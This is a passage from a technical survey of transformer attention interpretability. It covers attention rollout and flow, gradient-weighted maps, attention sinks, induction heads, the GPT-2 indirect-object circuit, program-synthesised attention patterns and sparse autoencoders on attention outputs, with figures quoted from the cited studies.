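Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe, and computes the maximum flow from a final position down to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, position 2 can send min(0.4, 0.6) + min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.6 to token 1, and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 to token 2. The method computes each token's flow separately, so the figures need not sum to 1. In deeper networks the paths share pipes, and finding the maximum takes an algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023) rejected flow as too computationally demanding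 for large language models.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They then replaced each word with an unknown-word symbol and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, rollout and flow did only slightly better than raw attention. Their correlations with input gradients were 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

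Both methods assume that attention and the residual stream contribute equally at every layer, and that all heads and all value vectors matter equally. They ignore the MLPs and, like raw attention weights, cannot show that a word counted against the answer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention propagates, not of how the hidden states change.

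In models that generate text, both methods also favour the start of the input, as Abnar and Zuidema themselves pointed out. Every position can attend to the early tokens, but only a few can attend to the late ones. *AtMan* adapted rollout to such models and reported an average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which perturbs attention and measures the effect.

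### Weighting by gradients

Rollout produces the same map for every output. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) used gradients to make the map specific to one output. Their method assigns the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes it backwards through every layer, including the MLPs, dividing it among the inputs according to how much each contributed. In each attention layer, they multiply this relevance by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the attention weight, discard negative products, average over heads and add the identity matrix. They then multiply the layers' matrices to get the map, as in rollout.

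A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself, which is easier to implement:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

Here A is a head's attention pattern, ∇A is the gradient with respect to A, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. R starts as the identity matrix.

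In the earlier restaurant review, suppose the attention weights are 0.5 on "good service" and 0.3 on "horrible garbage", and the gradients of the "negative" logit are −1 and 2. Raw attention would rank "good service" first, but the products of weight and gradient are −0.5 and 0.6, so the map keeps only "horrible garbage".

The 2020 paper tested its maps on an image classifier by progressively removing pixels and measuring the classifier's accuracy. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve.

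| Map | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

When the most relevant pixels are removed first, using gradients and relevance in the last layer alone gives about 6 of the 7 points gained over raw attention, and tracing through the other layers adds only about one.

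Later methods have mostly kept the gradients. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) lists several successors that use them. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a weight, while removing a word is a large change. Discarding negative products hides evidence against an answer. The 2021 version accounts for MLPs only indirectly, through the gradients. Gradient-weighted maps still had violations in Liu and colleagues' polarity test.

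### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the problem while trying to save memory during long text generation by storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens. With Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens) of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. The model still put much of its attention on them, and the paper calls such tokens attention sinks. If a sink holds 0.8 of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by five.

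Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3, using 64-token sequences.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

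Repetition removes the sink in the last three models because identical tokens then have identical hidden states, and the attention spreads over all of them. In a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt goes to the token that marks the beginning of the text, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the surplus goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to. Gu and colleagues supported this by training models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. These models did not form sinks. They also found that the first token's value vectors are unusually short in Llama 3 8B, so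 heads that attend to it copy little from it.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token, whose value vector is the shortest. They argue that attending to such a token is useful because repeated attention would otherwise blend the tokens' representations until they were hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through the model without the beginning-of-text token than with it. This suggests they are right, but Gemma was trained to rely on that token, and removing it may disrupt the model in other ways.

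How the weights produce a sink seems to differ between models. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest GPT-2, where the first position gets 56% of the attention in layers 4 to 11. GPT-2 adds a constant vector b to every query, so each score includes a term b · k_j that is the same for every reading position. This term is very large for the first position because the first MLP layer amplifies that position's encoding along coordinates that the key matrices pick up. Setting b to zero cut the sink to 25%. Giving the first position the second position's encoding cut it to 1.7%, while blanking out the first token left it at 56%.

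Many models without a query bias still have sinks, so this circuit cannot be universal. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink in Llama-2-7B appears around layer 2, where the length of the first token's vector jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that the extreme activations accompanying sinks originate in one layer in each model.

Some sinks carry a substantial update. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers that look the same in an attention map. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these to zero changed almost nothing. The other kind had value vectors of normal length and broadcast nearly the same update to every position. Setting these to zero changed the model's later representations substantially, but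 replacing them with the sink's value from another image had a much smaller effect, so the broadcast update is mostly a constant that does not depend on the image.

### Models with fewer sinks

If attention sinks exist so that heads can do nothing, giving heads another way to do nothing should make sinks unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the attention output by a learned gate that depends on the query and is often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. This was true of both dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

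The results were more mixed in vision transformers. Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the sinks that carry little, which had averaged 0.25 per image, but raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for shared information and penalising attention for carrying it reduced the broadcasting sinks to 0.53. ImageNet accuracy was about the same with gating alone (61.0%) as with these additions (60.6%). Registers, which are extra tokens with no content, only moved the sinks to new positions.

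Language models that generate by diffusion, filling in masked text over several steps, have attention sinks that move or vanish from one step to the next. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that masking these sinks reduces the models' performance only slightly.

### What sinks do to heat maps

The sink appears as a bright stripe at the first token, with everything else dark. Deleting the stripe and rescaling the rest, as people often do, can be more misleading than leaving it in. Suppose an idle head puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink, 0.015 on "Sally" and 0.005 on "Bob". After rescaling, "Sally" has 0.75 and "Bob" 0.25, so a head that did almost nothing appears to focus on "Sally". Multiplying the weights by vector lengths before any rescaling avoids this, because it shrinks the sinks that carry little and leaves the broadcasting ones visible.

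Rollout makes the problem worse. In a model that generates text, the first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives the first position a weight of 0.8, each layer transfers 0.4 of the remaining credit, and after L layers the first token holds 1 − 0.6^L of the total. That is 92% after five layers and 99.4% after ten, regardless of the text.

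Gated models should have cleaner attention maps, but their attention weights can still be misleading. A gate near zero suppresses a head's output no matter how sharply the head attends, so a fair measure of the head's contribution has to include the gate as well as the value vectors.

### Following the content

Recent methods take more account of what the vectors contain. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, introduce UNPACK, which starts from the logit of the predicted token and traces credit backwards. When a head contributes directly to that logit, UNPACK divides its credit among the positions it read, according to

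a_ij × (how far f(x_j) points in the direction that raises the logit)

measured relative to an average. A position can therefore receive negative credit. In the toy example, "Bob" made the largest contribution by length, but it would count against the answer if its vector pointed away from the direction for "Sally". UNPACK then asks which earlier components made the head attend to each position, and continues through attention and MLP layers down to the input tokens. In its basic form it uses the direction of the copied vectors only at this first step and relies on attention weights alone further back.

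Chen and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should end with "Alice". "Alice" received the most credit in 97 of 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, and in all 100 in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The model only has to copy that name, so the treatment of "Bob" is more informative. The first "Bob" kept strong credit while the second lost it, as expected from earlier work showing that GPT-2 uses the repetition to rule Bob out. The pattern disappeared when the prompt used three different names. This is good evidence that the method tracks a known mechanism, but it comes from a single, unusually well-understood task. Attribution graphs trace features instead of whole components, but they require training extra networks.

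The best broader comparison of faithfulness is on images. Token activation maps, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, measure how strongly the vector at each image position points towards the generated word, without using attention weights. *AnswerMap* compares them with rollout and the 2021 gradient method on Qwen3-VL-4B, using the pointing and deletion tests described earlier.

| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed, reading text in images | Answers changed, objects and relations |
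| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Rollout did about as well as a random map, and attention sinks are a likely cause. On questions about text, deleting the regions it marked changed only about half as many answers as deleting those marked by raw attention from the best single layer. Token activation agreed slightly better than the gradient method with where the model pointed, but deleting the regions it marked changed fewer answers, and only about half as many on objects and relations. A position whose vector points towards the word "horse" may well show the horse without being what the model used to answer. Gradients measure the output's sensitivity directly, which may be why the gradient method, which dates from 2021, still does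 better on the deletion test.

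## Giving individual attention heads a role

A heat map explains one output on one text, but a name such as "previous-token head" is a claim about what a head does on any text. To name a head, researchers usually look at its attention pattern on some examples and guess its job. They then turn the guess into a score, such as the average weight the head puts on the previous token. Finally, they ablate or patch the head to test whether the model relies on it for that job, though some early work omitted this step.

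### Syntactic heads and pruning

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) scored each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base on how well it identified grammatically related words. For each word in a set of Wall Street Journal sentences, they took the other word with the most attention weight as the head's prediction. Many related words are adjacent, so they also scored a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed distance.

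| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noun and determiner ("the cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations, one head | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for noun modifiers does little better than the rule in the last column, while the heads for determiners and objects do much better. No single head is good at syntax as a whole. Another head is fairly good at finding the earlier phrase that a later one refers to (65%, against 69% for a small rule-based program).

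In BERT, the head that links objects to their verbs mostly attends to the separator token when the current word is not a noun. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to this token as a no-op when their function does not apply. Later accounts of attention sinks build on the same idea. But Clark and colleagues did not ablate the syntactic heads, so their scores show that some attention patterns match grammar, not that BERT needs those heads to process grammar.

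Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned heads from translation models to test which ones the models need. The models had 48 heads in the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. The researchers called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if, on some grammatical relation, it beat by at least 10% a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. They also found a head in the first layer that tends to point to the rarest words in the sentence.

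They then multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. With only 10 encoder heads left, an English–Russian model scored 0.15 BLEU below the full model's score of about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. The gates on heads with recognisable roles closed last. When very few heads remained, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too, so further training can change a head's role.

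Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In an English–French model with 96 encoder heads, only 8 made a significant difference when removed alone, and in half of those cases the translations got better. To remove many heads at once, they ranked them by

importance of head h = average of |o_h · ∂loss/∂o_h|

where o_h is the head's output. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance noticeably suffered, and after that it fell sharply. So most heads are dispensable one at a time, but not all together. Voita and colleagues could prune much further, probably in part because their remaining heads had a chance to adapt.

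Theoretical work offers some reasons for this mix of specialisation and redundancy. In the toy model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), roughly one head per hidden feature is necessary, and the rest can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing the key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, until each head has too few dimensions.

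### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence by making [B] more likely after [A][B] … [A]. In the Aunt Sally prompt, A would be "Aunt" and B would be "Sally". The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from "Sally" to the token before it and writes a record of "Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head in the later layer computes a query that matches keys containing this record, so it attends to "Sally". Its OV circuit then copies the name and raises its logit.

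In the notation used earlier, the residual stream vector at position j now includes the previous-token head's output, (W_O W_V)_prev x_(j−1). The induction head's score for position j therefore includes the term

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (W_O W_V)_prev x_(j−1) / √d

which is large when the token at i is the same as the token just before j. A model with a single layer cannot do this, because no earlier head has recorded what came before each token. According to Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, GPT-2 also seems to have a second mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first "Aunt" to the second and the induction head shifts it forward by one.

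Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens are useful because neither grammar nor a familiar phrase can explain the attention. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured prefix matching by drawing 100 random tokens, repeating the sequence, and computing

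induction score = average over the second copy of a_(i, i−99)

For example, token 150 is the same as token 50, so the score uses the weight that position 150 puts on token 51.

The result depends on how much text repeats. Kissane and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that scores below 0.3 when only one token before the prediction matches and above 0.7 when two or more do.

A high score also leaves open what else the head does. Olsson and colleagues give three examples from a model with 13 billion parameters.

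| What the head does on other text | Prefix matching | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats earlier text word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches lines of the same type, such as "month, animal" | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal-copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three. The other two may be applying the same rule to more abstract representations, in which an English word and its French translation, for example, are similar.

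Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. When they ablated the induction heads in small models without MLP layers, almost all of this difference disappeared. Ablation also greatly reduced the difference in small models with MLPs. The heads' own contribution is harder to determine in those models, because removing a head can disturb the MLPs that use its output.

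"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of heads in its largest models, so the evidence there is mostly about timing. Induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in the same period the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context grows from under 0.15 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) to about 0.4. Other mechanisms that combine heads could have formed then too. One experiment changed the architecture to let each key include some of the previous token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, but large models may use other mechanisms as well.

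### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, performs a complete task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On average, it gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name. The task is still a standard test case, and Chen and colleagues used prompts of this kind to check UNPACK. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right.

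They mainly used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or the queries of particular later heads, and kept all other heads from passing it on. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrank, that path mattered. Working backwards from the logits, they found three main groups of heads.

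| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Second "John" | First "John", or the token after it | A signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Last token | Second "John" | Pass this signal to the name movers' queries |
| Name mover heads | Last token | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |

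The three name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream vector of a name and applied each head's OV circuit and the model's output matrix. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers depend on the four S-inhibition heads to choose between the names. Patching the path from those heads to the name movers' queries moved attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

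Induction heads would normally attend to the word after the first "John" and predict that it comes next, but here the model uses their output as evidence that "John" is a repeat. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information: which name to avoid (the token signal) and where it stands (the positional signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with other names, with the names' positions swapped, or both. A simple sum fits the results well:

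logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the positional signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one of the two names. With unrelated names in the right positions, the formula gives 2.31 and the measured value was 2.45. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, meaning the model gave "John" the higher score. The positional signal therefore has a larger effect than the token signal.

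Kissane and colleagues used sparse features to show that the positional signal encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Wang and colleagues had not identified the signal in their earlier work. They had ruled out absolute position, because adding text before the sentence made no difference, and expected the signal to be the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

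When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLPs, the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. The circuit also helped them predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

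### Programs that reproduce attention patterns

If a head's name is accurate, a researcher should be able to write down its attention pattern without running the head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this by hand on two-layer models and described the results in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Replacing a previous-token head's pattern with exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the loss increase that ablating the head would cause. For an induction head, a simple rule avoided about 65%, and adding two-token matches to the rule raised this to about 75%.

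In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated the idea. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the largest weights. The model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights. The function could use standard language-processing libraries to find nouns, verbs and so on. The model then revised the function once, based on the examples where it had worked best and worst. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

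They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

overlap = Σ min(a_ij, â_ij) / Σ max(a_ij, â_ij)

where a_ij is the head's weight and â_ij the program's. Take the toy head from the Aunt Sally example, with weights of 0.971, 0.018 and 0.011. A program that puts everything on "Sally" has an overlap of 0.971 / 1.029, or 94%. The measure is stricter than it looks. Because the weights in each row sum to 1, a program that places a share m of the attention correctly scores m / (2 − m), so an overlap of 69% means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

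For each head, Hayes and colleagues selected the program with the highest overlap from the whole library. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives lower means for the first two models, 61% and 67%. BERT, which attends in both directions, was much harder to fit. In every model, a substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%.

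They then replaced the heads' attention patterns with those the programs produced, starting with the heads whose programs overlapped most. Each head kept its own value and output weights, so the programs had to reproduce where the head attends but not what it copies. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program in place of a first-token one, raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced.

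Zero ablation is the more informative comparison. Replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the effects of replacement and deletion were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced, but deletion preserved nearly as much accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were removed.

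Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the function of up to 30–40% of heads. The benchmarks do not support this for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because a test that the model passes without a head cannot show that a program captures that head's function. The perplexity results are better evidence, at least for GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

The heads with the best-fitting programs are often attention sinks, as Hayes and colleagues infer from the TinyLlama result. A program that always attends to the first token fits such a head well but explains little. It can also miss the head's actual function. For example, a program that never checks for apostrophes would overlap nearly perfectly with Barbero and colleagues' apostrophe head on most text. Programs from the wrong category may have done so much damage because they make idle sink heads copy from real words.

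For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was not the one written for that head. Programs written for the head itself had a mean overlap of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. So the language model was not very good at working out what a head does from examples of its attention. The high scores come from searching a large library of rules, some general enough to fit many heads. In Llama-3B, a few recurring programs were the best fit for nearly all heads, even though the heads behave differently in detail.

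### Where the names break down

Most heads are named for what they do on a narrow set of texts. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and "S-inhibition head" describes a role that exists only when a text repeats one of several names. If the template is changed slightly so that both "John" and "Mary" repeat, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second occurrence of each, which the name does not cover. A head's importance seems to carry over between texts somewhat better than its role does. Michel and colleagues removed each head separately and found that the effects on two different datasets had a correlation above 0.5.

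Ablation can also hide a head's role, because other heads may take over. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little began copying the name, and the two heads that work against the answer did so less strongly. Wang and colleagues called eight of the replacement heads "backup name movers", but only four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. They suspected that heads take over because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test this.

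Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. This held when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the original preference for "Mary". Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning.

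The most basic problem is that one head can do several unrelated jobs. Researchers call such heads polysemantic, as they do neurons. Gould and colleagues (2023) studied successor heads, which continue ordered sequences, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday", and found one that also helps to complete acronyms. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found a head in layer 10 that copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Ablating this head hurt performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in that layer. A researcher who tested only one of the tasks would have given the head a correct but incomplete name. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different jobs.

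## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

If most heads do several jobs, knowing which head is involved doesn't tell us much about what it writes on a particular text. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of whole attention layers, without assuming that the head is the right unit of analysis. This combined the two families of methods, because the SAE splits the layer's output into features and the attention pattern then shows which heads and earlier words each feature came from. Most of the work was on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. Later groups have trained such SAEs on much larger models and found some problems with them.

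### Splitting up a layer's output

Before the output projection, each head h has a weighted average of its value vectors at reading position i:

z_h = Σ_j a_ij v_j

In GPT-2 small this is 64 numbers for each of the layer's 12 heads. Kissane and colleagues joined the 12 vectors end to end into one vector z of 768 numbers and trained an SAE to rebuild it:

z = Σ_k f_k d_k + b + ε

Here f_k is the strength of feature k, d_k is its direction (a vector of length 1), b is a constant and ε is the error. Each dictionary had 24,576 features, except those for layers 5 and 7, which had 49,152.

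They trained one SAE on all the heads together because a feature might be spread over several heads, and a separate SAE for each head would break it up. They used z, the concatenated head outputs before the output projection W_O, because each head still has its own 64 dimensions there, and W_O mixes the heads. Since W_O is linear, they expected to find the same features on either side of it.

### Tracing a feature to heads and words

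Each feature direction d_k also has 12 slices of 64 numbers, one per head. Weight-based head attribution compares the lengths of the slices:

share of head h in feature k = ‖d_k,h‖ / Σ_g ‖d_k,g‖

where g runs over all the heads in the layer. In an invented layer with two heads, a feature whose slices have lengths 0.96 and 0.28 gets shares of 0.77 and 0.23. The calculation needs only the SAE's weights, so it describes the feature in general and not its use on one text. It is a rough measure. A long slice may point in a direction that W_O shrinks, in which case it adds little to the residual stream.

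Direct feature attribution (DFA) does the same job for a particular text. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constants, a feature's strength is the dot product of its encoder vector w_k with z. This splits into one term per head, and each of those splits into one term per source position:

w_k · z = Σ_h w_k,h · z_h = Σ_h Σ_j a_ij (w_k,h · v_j)

with each head using its own weights and values. With the pattern fixed, the split is exact.

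The toy head from the Aunt Sally example puts 0.971 of its attention on "Sally" and 0.018 on "Bob". Suppose one feature stands for "the next word is Sally", and that w · v is 3 at "Sally" and 0 at "Bob". DFA attributes 2.91 of the feature's strength to "Sally" and none to "Bob". Another feature might stand for "a man appeared earlier", with w · v equal to 0 at "Sally" and 20 at "Bob". All of its strength, 0.36, comes from "Bob". The heat map is identical for both features, but they carry information from different words.

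The same step can be repeated further back. If we also fix the scale factors of the normalisation before each layer, every value vector is a sum of contributions from earlier layers, including the features of earlier attention layers. Kissane and colleagues released a tool that traces these contributions back through the layers of GPT-2 small, but it cannot trace them through an MLP layer, because the MLP is not linear.

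### What the features look like

Two of the researchers judged 30 randomly chosen features per layer. For each feature, they looked at the 20 texts on which it was most active, some texts on which it was less active, the tokens whose logits it raised, and its DFA. They called a feature interpretable if they could see a clear pattern throughout. The table gives some of their results. "Loss recovered" is the share of the increase in loss from zero ablation that the reconstruction avoids.

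| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

In GPT-2 small, L0 never exceeded 21, every layer after the first recovered between 76% and 90% of the loss, and raters judged 80% of the sampled features interpretable. The Gemma-2B figures look weaker, but they come from one layer, and the uncertainty interval for interpretability, based on 30 features, includes 80%. The clearest difference is that Gemma's reconstruction used 90 active features to recover no more of the loss than GPT-2's worst layer did with 20. The researchers left out features that almost never fire, and they acknowledge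 that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline, which would make any reconstruction look good.

They examined a few features much more closely, in a small two-layer model. One fires when "board" should come next by induction, such as on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. On random repeated tokens, it fired only where "board" had come next before. It did not fire when a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk" made "board" the obvious next word, but it did when "chalkboard" was added earlier in the sentence. When they ablated the feature, 82% of the rise in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. One induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. These tests are stronger evidence than a label based on reading 20 examples, but few features have been studied this closely.

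The same head had a weight share of at least 0.6 in 586 features. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for "a given token is next by induction", compared with 3 of 500 features in which the head had little weight. A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary may therefore need tens of thousands of features for induction alone, more than the 16,384 in this dictionary.

Other features depend on several heads. For one feature, which is active inside questions beginning with "Which", three heads each contributed more than 10% of the variance. When the feature was strongly active, over 95% of the variance came from the "Which" tokens. No single head's attention pattern would have revealed this feature, although different mechanisms may have led the heads to attend to the same word.

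*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports features for continuing a number sequence, spotting a repeated token, copying a name and suppressing an earlier word. The decoder slices linked these features to the heads that earlier researchers had identified as doing those jobs. This agreement is reassuring, but the researchers admit that they knew what to look for and so probably noticed familiar families more easily. A less expected feature predicts "half" after phrases such as "two and a". The researchers would have guessed that an MLP layer does this, because it requires combining two conditions.

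### Counting the jobs of each head

Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by looking for a common theme among the ten features with the largest weight share for each head.

| Top ten features | Heads |
| --- | --- |
| All related | 14 |
| All related but one or two | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The estimate that about 90% of heads do several jobs counts every head outside the first row. If the eight near misses have one job each, the figure is 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 (head 10 in layer 5, counting both from zero) track the topic of the text and raise the logits of related words. The annotator called the head polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, though "keeps track of the topic" would be a reasonable single description.

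Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a head in the first row may have further jobs that it shares with other heads. Ten features per head is at most 120 per layer, less than 0.5% of the dictionary, and the ranking favours features that rely on one head. Kissane and colleagues treat those 14 heads only as candidates, including head 8.1, whose features all copy prepositions such as "with" and "for" from earlier in the text.

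Ablation confirmed the result for one mixed head, the digit-copying head in layer 10. I think the survey is good evidence that single-job heads are uncommon in GPT-2 small, but the exact percentage means little.

### Two induction heads that are not duplicates

Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and it was unclear why the model would need both. Their top features suggested that the heads respond to repetitions of different lengths. Features in head 5.1 fired mostly where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as in ABC … AB, while those in head 5.5 required only one repeated token.

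Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without the SAE. On random repeated tokens, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 when a single token matched, while head 5.1 reached that score only when at least two tokens matched.

They also took real passages with a longer match and replaced one token, A in the example, so that only B still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. If the heads were copies of each other, the change should have affected them equally.

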